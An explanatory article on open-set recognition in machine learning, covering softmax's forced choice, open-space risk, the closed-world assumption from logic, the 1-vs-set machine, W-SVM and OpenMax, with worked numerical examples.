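# Open-Set Recognition and the Open-World Assumption in Machine Learning

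## The closed-set assumption and the option of answering "unknown"

Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that builds classifiers able to answer "unknown". An ordinary classifier relies on the closed-set assumption that every input it receives in use belongs to a class seen in training. An open-set classifier drops that assumption, assigning inputs to known classes where it can and rejecting the rest. In open-world learning, people then label the rejected inputs, and the system adds the new classes to its list. Most of the research comes from computer vision, although speech and document classifiers also receive inputs from unknown classes.

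*Toward Open Set Recognition*, the 2013 paper by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues that first defined the problem formally, illustrates it with a raccoon. The class of interest is "dog", and the other training images show frogs and birds. An ordinary classifier shown a raccoon will give it one of these three labels, most likely "dog", even though none of them is right.

### Scores, softmax and the forced choice

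A neural network that classifies images ends by computing one number for each class, and a higher number means a better match. These scores can take any size, so most networks pass them through the softmax function. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people usually read them as probabilities. The scores in this example are invented:

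| Photo | Scores for dog, bird, frog | Softmax output for dog, bird, frog |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% |
| A raccoon | 2, −2, −3 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% |

For the dog, e to the sixth power is about 403 and the three exponentials sum to about 413.5, so the probability of "dog" is about 403/413.5, or 97.6%. The raccoon's score for each class is four points lower, but the output is identical because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. The division cancels out the low overall level of the raccoon's scores, which might have been a sign that something was wrong. The 97.6% is the probability that the photo shows a dog, given that it shows a dog, a bird or a frog, and a photo of a raccoon doesn't meet that condition.

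Some unfamiliar inputs produce nearly equal scores for the three classes, so each class gets a probability of about a third. A simple way to catch these inputs is to set a threshold, say 80%, and answer "unknown" whenever the top class falls below it. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried this on deep image networks and found that it helps somewhat, but not much, because only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class. In one of their examples, a network labels a picture of rocks "baseball". They also examined "fooling" images, which other researchers had constructed to look like nothing in particular to a person but get a very high probability for some class. One likely way to produce such a high probability is to lower the scores of the other classes, which shrinks the sum that softmax divides by.

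Older classifiers without a softmax layer have the same problem. A support vector machine, the standard method before deep networks, represents each image as a point in a feature space (a space of numerical descriptions in which one can measure distances) and draws a flat boundary between the dogs and everything else in the training set. It labels any point on the dogs' side "dog", however far that point lies from the dogs it was trained on. Most of that side is open space, the region far from all known examples, and Scheirer and colleagues based their definition on the risk of labelling points there.

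### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Suppose the designer adds a folder of cats, cars and trees and labels it "other". The examples in that folder are known unknowns: they are available in training but belong to none of the classes the system should recognize. The raccoon is an unknown unknown, since its class is absent from training altogether. The vocabulary comes from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, and *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) extended it to four categories. One of these is the "unknown known" class, for which the system has no examples but does have some description, such as that zebras look like striped horses. Recognizing such classes is a separate field, zero-shot learning. The designer has much less to work from with the raccoon, which has neither examples nor a description.

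Adding examples to a catch-all "other" class helps it catch things that resemble those examples, and Scheirer and colleagues accept this approach where a good sample of the alternatives is available. But training settles the boundary only where there are examples. Cats, cars and trees fix the edge of "dog" only on the sides where they lie, and a raccoon may lie on a side with no examples. Scheirer and colleagues also quote two earlier researchers, Zhou and Huang, who wrote that "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way." Things that are not dogs may have nothing in common with one another, even though dogs have a good deal in common.

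Designers often train object detectors on millions of negative examples from thousands of classes, but the detectors are still biased toward the negatives the designers thought to collect. Even if the list of negative classes were complete, nobody could gather enough examples of the one class of interest to balance them. An "other" class therefore helps with the unknowns the designer has foreseen, by turning them into known unknowns, but it doesn't help with the rest.

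### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Several research fields build systems that hold back from an answer, and they differ in what sets off the refusal.

A classifier that rejects ambiguous inputs gives no answer when two known classes fit about equally well, as with a blurred photo that could show a bird or a frog. Geng and colleagues point out that such a classifier still relies on the closed-set assumption that one of the known classes is correct.

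Anomaly detection separates normal inputs from abnormal ones but does not sort the normal ones into classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "not-hotdog detector", for which steak, rice and cats are all anomalies.

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not their class is new. A pencil sketch of a dog can count as out-of-distribution for a system trained on photographs of dogs.

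Open-set recognition has to do two jobs at once, naming the known classes correctly and rejecting inputs that belong to none of them.

The borders are less clear in practice. Yang and colleagues note that research on out-of-distribution detection focuses on new classes, and they treat it as generally interchangeable with open-set recognition when the task is classification. The distinction between ambiguity and novelty matters more to a designer, because a threshold on softmax output responds to ambiguity and can miss a novel input like the raccoon in the table, which was not ambiguous between dog, bird and frog.

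### The closed world of logic and databases

The terms "closed world" and "open world" come from logic and predate this research. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked what a database should answer when it contains no entry on the matter. In the paper's example, if a search of an airline database finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. This is the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the system cannot establish as true counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, the connection might still exist despite the missing entry.

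The open-world assumption gives odd answers to everyday queries. Reiter describes a small table of which teachers teach which students, and asks who does not teach student B. Two of the four teachers have no entry pairing them with B, but under this assumption the answer is nobody, because no entry states that any particular teacher does not teach B. Getting the expected answer would require recording every such negative fact, and negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Reiter observes in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) that an airline would have to list every route it does not fly, including Vancouver to Moscow and Toronto to Bombay.

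The convenience depends on the list being complete. If the compiler of the timetable left out a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Chicago because they did not know whether it existed, a reader applying the closed-world assumption would conclude that it did not, which might be wrong. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that flight 7 or flight 8 goes to Toulouse, but not which. Nothing in the database proves that flight 7 goes there, so the assumption implies that it does not, and the same reasoning applies to flight 8. Together, these two conclusions contradict the recorded fact. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, a restricted form of statement that cannot express such either-or facts.

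Logic programming languages such as Prolog use a closely related rule for negation, which Clark (1978) described in *Negation as Failure*. Under this rule, a query procedure infers "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that every negative fact inferred this way follows from a "completed" version of the database, which in effect takes the stated ways for something to be true as the only ways.

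Reiter's closed-world assumption concerns whether a list of facts is complete, whereas recognition researchers use the term for whether a list of classes is complete. Yang and colleagues use it more broadly, for the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Reiter's assumption and the closed-set assumption lead to opposite errors. A closed-world database answers "no" to anything it does not contain, while a closed-set classifier cannot answer "no" and must assign every input to a known class, such as "dog". An open-set classifier is therefore more like a closed-world database than the names suggest, because it can reject an input, though its answer of "unknown" does not mean that anything is false.

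### From face recognition to language models

Face recognition had to deal with unknown people early on. Most passers-by whom a system compares with a watch list are not on it, but each of them still has a closest match on the list. Scheirer and colleagues credit earlier evaluation work by Phillips and colleagues with the basic approach, which counts the top score as a match only if it also reaches an operating threshold. Li and Wechsler likewise described open-set face recognition as requiring a reject option. These were mainly methods for testing systems, and Scheirer and colleagues knew of no formal definition of the problem outside them.

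Their own paper supplied one. It defined open-set recognition as minimizing two things together, the errors on the training data and the risk of labelling open space. It also proposed a measure of how incomplete a list of classes is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system should identify. If there are three, and both training and testing use only those three, openness is zero. If testing includes ten classes in total, openness rises to about 32%, and with a hundred it reaches about 76%. Geng and colleagues later found that the formula gives a negative number for three target classes, ten training classes and fifteen testing classes, so they replaced the count of target classes with the count of training classes. Both versions require knowing how many classes will appear in testing, which is possible in an experiment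 but seldom possible outside one.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) describes a cycle in which a system rejects unknowns, people label them and the system learns the new classes. Bendale and Boult's 2015 paper, which appeared at a major vision conference in 2016, turned to deep networks and replaced the softmax layer with one that also estimates the probability of an unknown class. The term "out-of-distribution detection" followed in 2017, according to Yang and colleagues, and research on it developed largely separately from open-set recognition.

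Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text from the internet, and the user supplies the class names at the moment of use. The model compares the image with each name and returns the closest. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argued that, despite this broad training, the closed-set assumption had only moved from the training data to the user's list of names. They ran 50,000 images through six such classifiers twice, once with the correct name among the options and once with it removed. Every answer in the second run was necessarily wrong, and they tested whether a confidence threshold could screen those answers out.

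It could not do so without accepting many wrong answers or rejecting most of the correct ones. When the threshold was loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half of the accepted answers were wrong. By the paper's figures, even the best of the six models, LanguageBind, gave the wrong name to more than 26,000 of the 50,000 images at that setting. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct rejected nearly nine in ten of the correct answers. Adding ever more names to the list did not help, because the extra names caused more misclassifications. The models in that test are no longer recent, but Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts and found that later releases were not necessarily better at recognizing them.

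Language models that write free text can give answers outside a fixed list of classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) measured how often such models name something outside the options in the prompt. For one model, LLaVA-OV, matching its off-list answers to the nearest listed class raised accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Many of those answers were evidently other names for listed classes, so an off-list answer is poor evidence that a model has noticed something unfamiliar.

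A model can also write "I don't know", but it is hard to get it to do so at the right times. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that had no proper answer, including questions with false premises or missing information. Training for step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains models directly to answer "I don't know" when appropriate, using prompts that indicate how much reward an abstention earns. On ordinary factual questions, a Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026). However, that test mainly measures knowledge of facts, which is a separate ability from noticing that a question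 has no answer.

In all of these cases the system produces a label or a sentence, which a person can still disregard. AI agents, by contrast, send messages, spend money and change files on behalf of a principal, the person or organization that grants their authority. An agent will eventually meet a situation that its principal did not anticipate. Computer security has long handled such cases with default deny, under which a system refuses any action that no rule permits. It is much less clear whether learned recognition can support something similar, with an agent's authority treated as a recognized region and the agent refusing whatever falls outside it or referring it to a person.

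## How open-space risk is defined and limited

Scheirer and colleagues express open-space risk as a fraction. The top is the amount of open space that a classifier labels as the class of interest, and the bottom is the total amount of space it labels that way:

R(f) = (∫ over O of f(x) dx) ÷ (∫ over S of f(x) dx)

Here x is a point in the feature space and f is the classifier, with f(x) = 1 where it labels x "dog" and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S is a ball large enough to contain both O and all the dogs in the training set. Since f is always 1 or 0, each integral gives the volume of the region labelled "dog", within O in the numerator and within S in the denominator. (Volume means length in one dimension and area in two.) The risk ranges from 0, when none of that region lies in open space, to 1, when all of it does.

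A classifier could reach a risk of 0 by accepting only a tiny region around one training photo, but it would then reject almost every dog. The definition of open-set recognition therefore adds the error on the training data. From some family of possible classifiers, the designer looks for the f that minimizes

R(f) + λE(f)

where E(f) measures the errors on the training examples, both dogs and known non-dogs, and λ is a constant that sets how heavily those errors count against open-space risk. The designer can also impose a hard limit, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances in face verification.

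### Why volume stands in for probability

Ideally, a designer would minimize the expected error over all inputs the system will receive. Calculating that error requires the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody knows. Designers usually minimize the error on the training data instead, which leaves out any class absent from training.

Scheirer and colleagues argue that designers also know where the positive examples lie, and therefore where they have no good basis for assigning a label. There they apply the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to all alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. Each label, known or unknown, is then equally likely at every point in open space. A constant probability cannot extend over an infinite space, because the total must be 1, so they confine the calculation to a finite region and treat probability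 as proportional to volume. They present the formula as only one possibility. A more precise version could include class probabilities, but those of the unknown classes are unknown and would require further assumptions.

The 2013 paper does not specify how far from the data open space begins. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) credits the usual definition to a 2014 follow-up. Under that definition, the designer chooses a radius r, and open space is everything in S that is farther than r from every training example.

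### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the feature space is a line, and the training examples of dogs lie at 0, 0.5 and 1. If each example covers the points within 0.5 of it, together they cover the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, which has length 2. If S runs from −10 to 10, the remaining 18 units are open space.

A classifier that accepts everything above −0.5 labels the interval from −0.5 to 10 as "dog", a length of 10.5. The part from 1.5 to 10 is open space, so the risk is 8.5/10.5, or about 0.81. A classifier that accepts only values from −0.5 to 2.5 labels a length of 3, of which a length of 1 is open space, so its risk is 1/3. If it stopped at 1.5, its risk would be 0.

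If S instead ran from −100 to 100, the first classifier's risk would rise to 98.5/100.5, about 0.98. The second's would stay at 1/3 because its accepted region is bounded and does not grow with S. The risk also depends on r, and doubling r to 1 lowers the second classifier's risk from 1/3 to 1/6 even though its output for each input stays the same.

### From a half-space to a slab

A linear support vector machine behaves like the first classifier in the example. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the input "dog" when the total is positive. This score rises steadily with distance from the boundary and has no upper limit, so the points farthest out on the dogs' side get the highest scores. Requiring a higher score only moves the boundary, and the accepted region is still a half-space.

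Scheirer and colleagues estimated the risk of a half-space by drawing one ball around the training data and a larger ball around that, and counting the shell between them as open space. The risk is roughly 1 − (inner radius ÷ outer radius)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, it is 99% if the outer radius is ten times the inner one. For one of their sets of image features, which had 3,780 dimensions, the estimate is practically 100% even if the outer ball is only 1% wider than the inner one.

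Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary linear support vector machine and compute its score for every training example.
2. Keep its boundary as the near plane, and put the far plane at the score of the highest-scoring dog.
3. Move each plane from one training score to the next, in either direction, as long as this lowers the sum of open-space risk and training error.
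4. Shift each plane a little further, by amounts the user sets, to settle where it lies between neighbouring examples.

The machine accepts whatever falls in the slab, the region between the planes. Computing the volume ratio directly may be intractable, so step 3 uses a substitute based on the slab's width. The substitute is the sum of two fractions. The first is the slab's width divided by the width needed to hold all the training dogs, and it penalizes a slab that is too wide. The second is the inverse of the first, and it penalizes a slab that is too narrow. A slab of exactly the needed width scores 1 + 1 = 2, and one twice or half as wide scores 2.5. Further terms let the user give extra weight to the space next to each plane.

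A slab has limited thickness but extends forever in every other direction. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, object that it still occupies infinite space, so an unknown class can lie between the planes at any distance from the dogs. Scheirer and colleagues put the slab's risk at zero because its share of a ball shrinks toward zero as the ball grows. But their formula divides by the accepted region alone, not by the whole ball. By that formula, a thin strip through the training data in two dimensions has a risk of about 90% when the outer radius is ten times the inner one. This is lower than the half-space's 99%, but it approaches 100% as the outer circle grows.

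The slab helped in practice on object recognition. Scheirer and colleagues trained on images from Caltech 256 and took the negative test images from ImageNet. The smaller of their two experiments used 88 classes, each serving in turn as the class of interest. They trained each classifier on 70 positive images and 14 images from each of five other classes, then tested it on 30 positives and 435 negatives drawn from all 87 other classes. The larger experiment used 212 classes and 6,330 negative test images.

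They compared classifiers by F-measure, which combines the share of acceptances that are correct with the share of positives found. Accuracy would be misleading, since a classifier that finds one of 100 positives and correctly rejects 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate. The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than other linear machines in all but one comparison. With only three negative classes in training, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear support vector machine. However, the standard machines used their software's default settings, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

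For face verification, the researchers enrolled 12 people from a public collection of photographs and added up to 82 impostors. With no impostors, the 1-vs-set and ordinary machines both did well and scored about the same. Once impostors were present, the 1-vs-set machine scored much higher, and the difference was statistically significant at every level tested.

### Scores that fall with distance

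A classifier can bound its accepted region in every direction only if its score falls in every direction away from known data. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) calls this a compact abating probability, meaning that the probability of class membership decreases, or abates, as a point moves from known data toward open space.

In the one-dimensional example, let the score be e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest training dog. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts points within 0.69 of a dog, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. The accepted region runs from −0.69 to 1.69 and has a risk of about 0.16. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 accepts points within 2.3 and raises the risk to 0.64, while any threshold of at least 0.61 reduces it to 0. In any number of dimensions, if the score is below the threshold everywhere beyond some distance from the nearest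 training example, the accepted region fits inside a finite number of balls of that radius, one around each example, so its volume is finite. A score that always decreased with distance but levelled off at 0.3 would never fall below a threshold of 0.2, so that threshold would accept the entire space.

The same 2014 paper introduced the Weibull-calibrated support vector machine, or W-SVM. A one-class model, trained only on positive examples, first rejects any input whose estimated probability of belonging to the class is below 0.001. For each remaining input, a second model estimates the probability that it belongs to the class and the probability that it does not belong to the known negative classes. The second model gets both estimates by fitting Weibull curves to classifier scores, a technique from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. The W-SVM accepts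 the input if the product of the two probabilities reaches a second threshold.

The recommended value for this second threshold is half the problem's openness. For three target classes, that is 0.16 if ten classes appear in testing and 0.38 if a hundred do. Geng and Chen object that designers usually know nothing about the unknown classes in advance, which makes this threshold hard to set. The bound does not depend on this threshold, because it comes from the one-class check. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) similarly notes that extreme value theory does not bound the accepted region by itself.

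### When a radial-basis support vector machine is bounded

A support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries by measuring similarity with a radial basis function, e^(−γ × distance²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Scheirer and colleagues described such machines in 2013 as having a bounded volume. This is true only under a condition that Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues worked out in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (2016).

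The machine's score is a sum of contributions from training examples, positive for dogs and negative for non-dogs, plus a constant b called the bias. Each contribution shrinks toward zero with distance, so far from all the examples the score is close to b. If b is negative, the machine rejects everything sufficiently far away, and the accepted region is bounded. If b is positive, it accepts everything sufficiently far away in all directions, so the region is unbounded. If b is zero, the outcome depends on the training data.

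Ordinary training can make b positive or negative. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that b was usually negative when they trained one class against all the others, probably because the negative examples tend to surround the positive ones in that case. When they trained one class against one other, b was negative only about half the time. Their method adds a penalty on b to the training objective and discards any candidate model whose b is not negative. They did not prove that settings chosen on part of the data always give a negative b on the full training set, but the settings did so in all their experiments.

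They compared this method with eight others on about twenty data sets, using 3, 6, 9 or 12 known classes and leaving the rest unknown. It ranked first on most measures. One of the two methods close behind it was PI-SVM (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014, *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*), which estimates the probability that an input belongs to a class and can leave the accepted region unbounded. Some of the lower-ranked methods guarantee a bounded region, so having one was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on these data.

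### What the theorems on combined and transformed models cover

Bendale and Boult extended the guarantee in two theorems, which their Nearest Non-Outlier method relies on. Theorem 1 concerns sums of abating scores with nonnegative weights. If each score is set to zero outside a region with no open-space risk, the sum is positive only where at least one score is positive. The accepted region therefore lies within the union of those regions and has no open-space risk either. A threshold on the sum exists for any desired level of risk. Their later OpenMax layer for deep networks also has a bounded-risk result.

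They warn that this does not cover every classifier that can reject. Rejecting inputs close to a linear boundary leaves the rest of the half-space accepted, and a softmax probability can stay near 1 far from all the data. The theorem guarantees that a zero-risk threshold exists, but they concede that there may be little or no generalization at that threshold. In the one-dimensional example, if r is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the covered region shrinks to three stretches with a total length of 0.6. If real dogs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, a classifier with zero risk then rejects at least 70% of them, including one at 0.25, midway between two training dogs. In their experiments, Bendale and Boult chose the threshold by testing on known classes and on others they had held out as unknown.

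Theorem 2 states that limiting open-space risk after a linear transformation of the feature space, including a projection that discards some dimensions, also limits it in the original space. Suppose each photo has two features, body shape and facial markings, and a projection keeps only body shape. The training dogs have body shapes of 0, 0.5 and 1 and facial markings of 0. A raccoon with a body shape of 0.5 and facial markings of 8 is far from all of them. After the projection, the raccoon and one of the dogs are both at 0.5 and get the same score, so no threshold can accept that dog and reject the raccoon.

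A classifier that accepts body-shape values from −0.5 to 1.5 has zero open-space risk if body shape is the only dimension. In the original two dimensions, it accepts a vertical strip 2 units wide. If the space is a square with sides of 20 units, the strip has an area of 40 square units, and discs of radius 0.5 around the three dogs cover less than 2 of them. The risk in the original space is therefore above 95%.

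This counterexample does not refute the theorem, because the theorem defines open space after the projection as every point that some open-space point lands on. The raccoon is in open space and lands on 0.5, so 0.5 counts as open space even though a training dog lies there. Every other point on the line also counts, because some photo with extreme facial markings lands on it. Under this definition, any classifier that accepts a stretch of the line, however short, has a risk of 1 in the projected space, so the theorem's proof of zero risk applies only to a classifier that accepts practically nothing. If open space after the projection instead means the region far from the projected training examples, which is what a designer would normally measure, the strip shows that the theorem's conclusion is false. Bendale and Boult note that their bounds are loose, and that a small risk after projection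 can correspond to one that grows exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

A nonlinear transformation can also change the risk, even if it discards nothing. Suppose a designer replaces the single feature x with its cube. The classifier that accepted −0.5 to 2.5 now accepts −0.125 to 15.625, and the open part, formerly 1.5 to 2.5, now runs from 3.375 to 15.625. The risk rises from 1/3 to 0.78, although the classifier still accepts the same photos. This is a general weakness of the principle of indifference, because "equally likely everywhere" means something different for each way of measuring the inputs.

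For deep networks, a guarantee of bounded open-space risk can mean almost nothing. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that if a network's inputs and the functions it computes are bounded, its features always fall inside a fixed box. Rejecting everything outside the box then bounds the risk, but it rejects no actual inputs because none land there. A classifier could therefore meet the bounded-risk requirement while labelling every raccoon "dog". The review concludes that the requirement matters for classifiers in unbounded spaces but not for deep features.

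### Bounded risk and the rate of missed unknowns

A bounded accepted region guarantees that the classifier rejects any input beyond a certain distance in its feature space, whatever the input's class. The rate of missed unknowns is the probability that an unknown input falls inside that region, so it depends on where unknowns occur, which the open-space formula leaves out. The table uses the earlier one-dimensional example, with training dogs at 0, 0.5 and 1, and r again set to 0.5.

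| Accepted region | Open-space risk | Missed if unknowns are spread evenly from −10 to 10 | Missed if unknowns all lie between 0 and 1 | Missed if unknowns all lie below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above −0.5 | 0.81 | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.33 | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A classifier with zero open-space risk misses every unknown if they all resemble dogs, as wolves might. The half-line classifier, with a risk of 0.81, misses none if the unknowns all lie on the other side of its boundary. If unknowns are spread evenly, as the principle of indifference would suggest, the rate of missed unknowns still depends on the total length the classifier accepts, not on the share of that length that is open space. The classifier in the last row has the lowest rate in that column, although it is useless for recognizing dogs and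 has the highest possible risk.

Deriving an error rate from a bounded region requires an assumption about the unknowns. Sharma and Mourya (2026) make one in *Beyond the Simplex*. They study classifiers that represent each class by a fixed point, called a prototype, and divide an input's distance to the nearest prototype by its average distance to the others. If all the prototypes are 10 units apart and the classifier accepts ratios up to 0.2, every accepted input lies within 2.5 units of a prototype. This bound holds without any assumption about unknown classes. To show that the rate of false acceptances also falls exponentially as dimensions are added, they assume that unknown inputs lie in nearly evenly spread directions from the centre. Unknowns that resemble one known class would violate this assumption because they would cluster in that class's direction. In their tests on ordinary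 and medical images, the raw ratio typically did worse than scores based on nearest neighbours or on the network's class scores.

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) instead defines risk as a probability from the start. The risk of accepting an input is the probability that it is unknown plus the probability that it belongs to a different known class. The risk of rejecting it is the probability that it belongs to any known class. If all mistakes count equally, the risk equals the probability that the decision is wrong. Computing it requires estimating how common unknowns are and where they lie, which Scheirer and colleagues avoided by using volume.

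## How OpenMax estimates the probability of an unknown class

OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's replacement for the softmax layer, estimates the probability that an input to a deep network belongs to an unknown class. A bounded region lets a classifier reject distant inputs but does not give this probability. OpenMax requires no retraining. It compares the network's output for each input with the typical outputs for the known classes, lowers the scores of classes that the input fits badly, and gives the removed score to an extra "unknown" class.

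### Mean activation vectors

The scores that a network passes to softmax are called activations, and the full list for one input is its activation vector. Bendale and Boult treat this vector as a description of the input, because related classes tend to have high activations together. A photo of a hammerhead shark produces a high activation for "hammerhead", fairly high ones for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for birds and baseballs. A fooling image may raise the hammerhead activation without raising the related ones. Its activation vector then looks unusual, even though softmax gives "hammerhead" a high probability.

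The first of OpenMax's two algorithms runs once, after training:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, average the activation vectors of the remaining images. The result is the mean activation vector, which represents the class's usual pattern.
3. Measure how far each image's activation vector lies from the mean for its class.
4. Fit a Weibull curve to the largest of these distances, separately for each class.

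The curve converts a distance d into a number between 0 and 1:

F(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

Here τ is the distance below which F is 0, λ sets the curve's scale and κ sets its shape. For example, if τ is 8 and λ and κ are both 2, an input at distance 8.45 gets an F of about 0.05, and one at distance 11 gets about 0.9. Each class needs its own curve because activations are more spread out in some classes than in others.

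### Why extreme value theory suits the largest distances

Most training images lie at moderate distances from their class mean, so a curve fitted to all of them would mainly describe the middle of the range. To decide whether an input is too far from the mean, OpenMax has to model the upper tail of the distances, where there are few examples. Extreme value theory limits the shapes this tail can take.

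*Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) sets out the two main theorems of extreme value theory. The first concerns the maximum of a large sample of independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that limit belongs to the generalized extreme value family, whatever the original distribution was. This family includes a reversed form of the Weibull distribution. The second theorem is that the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

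OpenMax does not follow either theorem exactly. It takes the largest distances from a single sample, which is closer to the second theorem, but fits a Weibull curve to them. Bendale and Boult cite earlier research in which the extreme scores of recognition systems followed that curve.

Both theorems also describe only the known class. An F of 0.9 means that, according to the fitted curve, the input lies farther out than 90% of the class's extreme examples. It does not mean the input has a 90% chance of being unknown.

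### Moving activation to the unknown class

The second algorithm runs on every new input:

1. Rank the classes by activation and select the top a of them.
2. For each selected class, measure the distance from the input's activation vector to the class mean and compute F.
3. Multiply the class's activation by a weight, 1 − ((a − i)/a) × F(d), where i is its rank.
4. Add up the activation removed in step 3 and assign the total to "unknown".
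5. Apply softmax to the revised activations, including the one for "unknown".
6. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The factor (a − i)/a makes the revision strongest for the top class and zero at rank a. A photo of a hammerhead lies far from the mean for a low-ranked class even when hammerheads are a known class, so that distance is weak evidence that the photo belongs to an unknown class.

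Suppose a network has three classes and all three are revised, so a is 3. The activations are 5, 2 and 1, and the input lies far from every class mean:

| Class | Activation | F | Weight | Revised activation | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 93.6% | 14.0% |
| Second | 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Unknown | none | none | none | 3.66 | none | 73.6% |

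The first class's activation falls by 3 and the second's by 0.66, so "unknown" has an activation of 3.66 and the total remains 8. If the input instead lies close to the first class's mean, with an F of 0.05, that class has an activation of 4.83 and a probability of about 93%, while "unknown" has a probability under 2%. With the other values unchanged, "unknown" becomes more probable than the first class once F exceeds about 0.65.

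The weight in step 3 uses F where the paper's printed formula has e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), which equals 1 − F. The printed expression is large for near inputs and small for distant ones. In the example, it would defeat the method's purpose by giving the distant input a 90% probability of belonging to the first class and rejecting the near one, with "unknown" at 59%. Bendale and Boult describe the Weibull cumulative probability, F, as the core of the rejection estimate, although a line in their proof matches the printed formula.

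Later restatements support the corrected form. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) describes the step as recalibrating activations by the cumulative probability of the distance. Ryan Sfeila, who wrote *MeROS*, a 2024 PyPI package based on OpenMax, noted apparent errors in the published algorithm. The package uses the same rank factor and removes more activation as the cumulative probability rises above its midpoint. Sfeila also added a penalty for inputs unusually close to the mean.

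The corrected formula still has a problem with negative activations. Multiplying a negative activation by a weight below 1 raises it, and the difference is subtracted from the activation for "unknown". The raccoon in the first section had scores of 2, −2 and −3. Even if it were as far as possible from all three class means, with every F equal to 1, "dog" and "unknown" would tie at about 46% each. Under the same conditions, activations of 5, −20 and −20 would give the first class more than 99%. Bendale and Boult's proof of bounded open-space risk relies on their earlier theorem about sums with nonnegative weights. Here the activations act as the weights, and some are negative, so the proof does not cover these cases.

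### The 2015 experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a standard image network of the time that correctly classified about 57% of images from its 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their test set had 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the known classes
- 15,000 images from 360 classes that ImageNet's organizers had dropped before the 2012 edition used for training
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class

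Bendale and Boult compared OpenMax with the unmodified network and with softmax using its best rejection threshold. They plotted F-measure and reported that OpenMax improved on thresholded softmax by 4.3%, or 3,450 more images handled correctly, and on the unmodified network by 12.3%, or 9,847 more images. These counts are 4.3% and 12.3% of the 80,000 test images, so the reported gains appear to be percentage points of accuracy rather than F-measure. The 1-vs-set machine, applied to the same activations, had an F-measure of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

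Half the unknown images in this test were fooling images, which OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting. The overall gain therefore overstates its advantage on photographs of new classes.

The experiment fitted each Weibull curve to the 20 largest distances and revised the activations of the top ten classes. Using more distances made OpenMax reject more unknown and fooling images, but with more than 20 it rejected too many known images. Revising fewer than ten activations lowered the F-measure, and revising more made almost no difference, because lower-ranked classes had very small activations.

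### Lookalikes and sample unknowns

OpenMax often misses unknown classes that resemble a known one. An unfamiliar shark species may activate the same related classes as a hammerhead, so its activation vector lies close to the hammerhead mean. The unknowns that OpenMax missed included images from classes close to a known class and images that only looked like a known class. Bendale and Boult conclude that the system will probably not reject fine-grained variants of known classes. A small object can also produce weak activations in a fairly normal pattern, which is one reason they kept the probability threshold in step 6.

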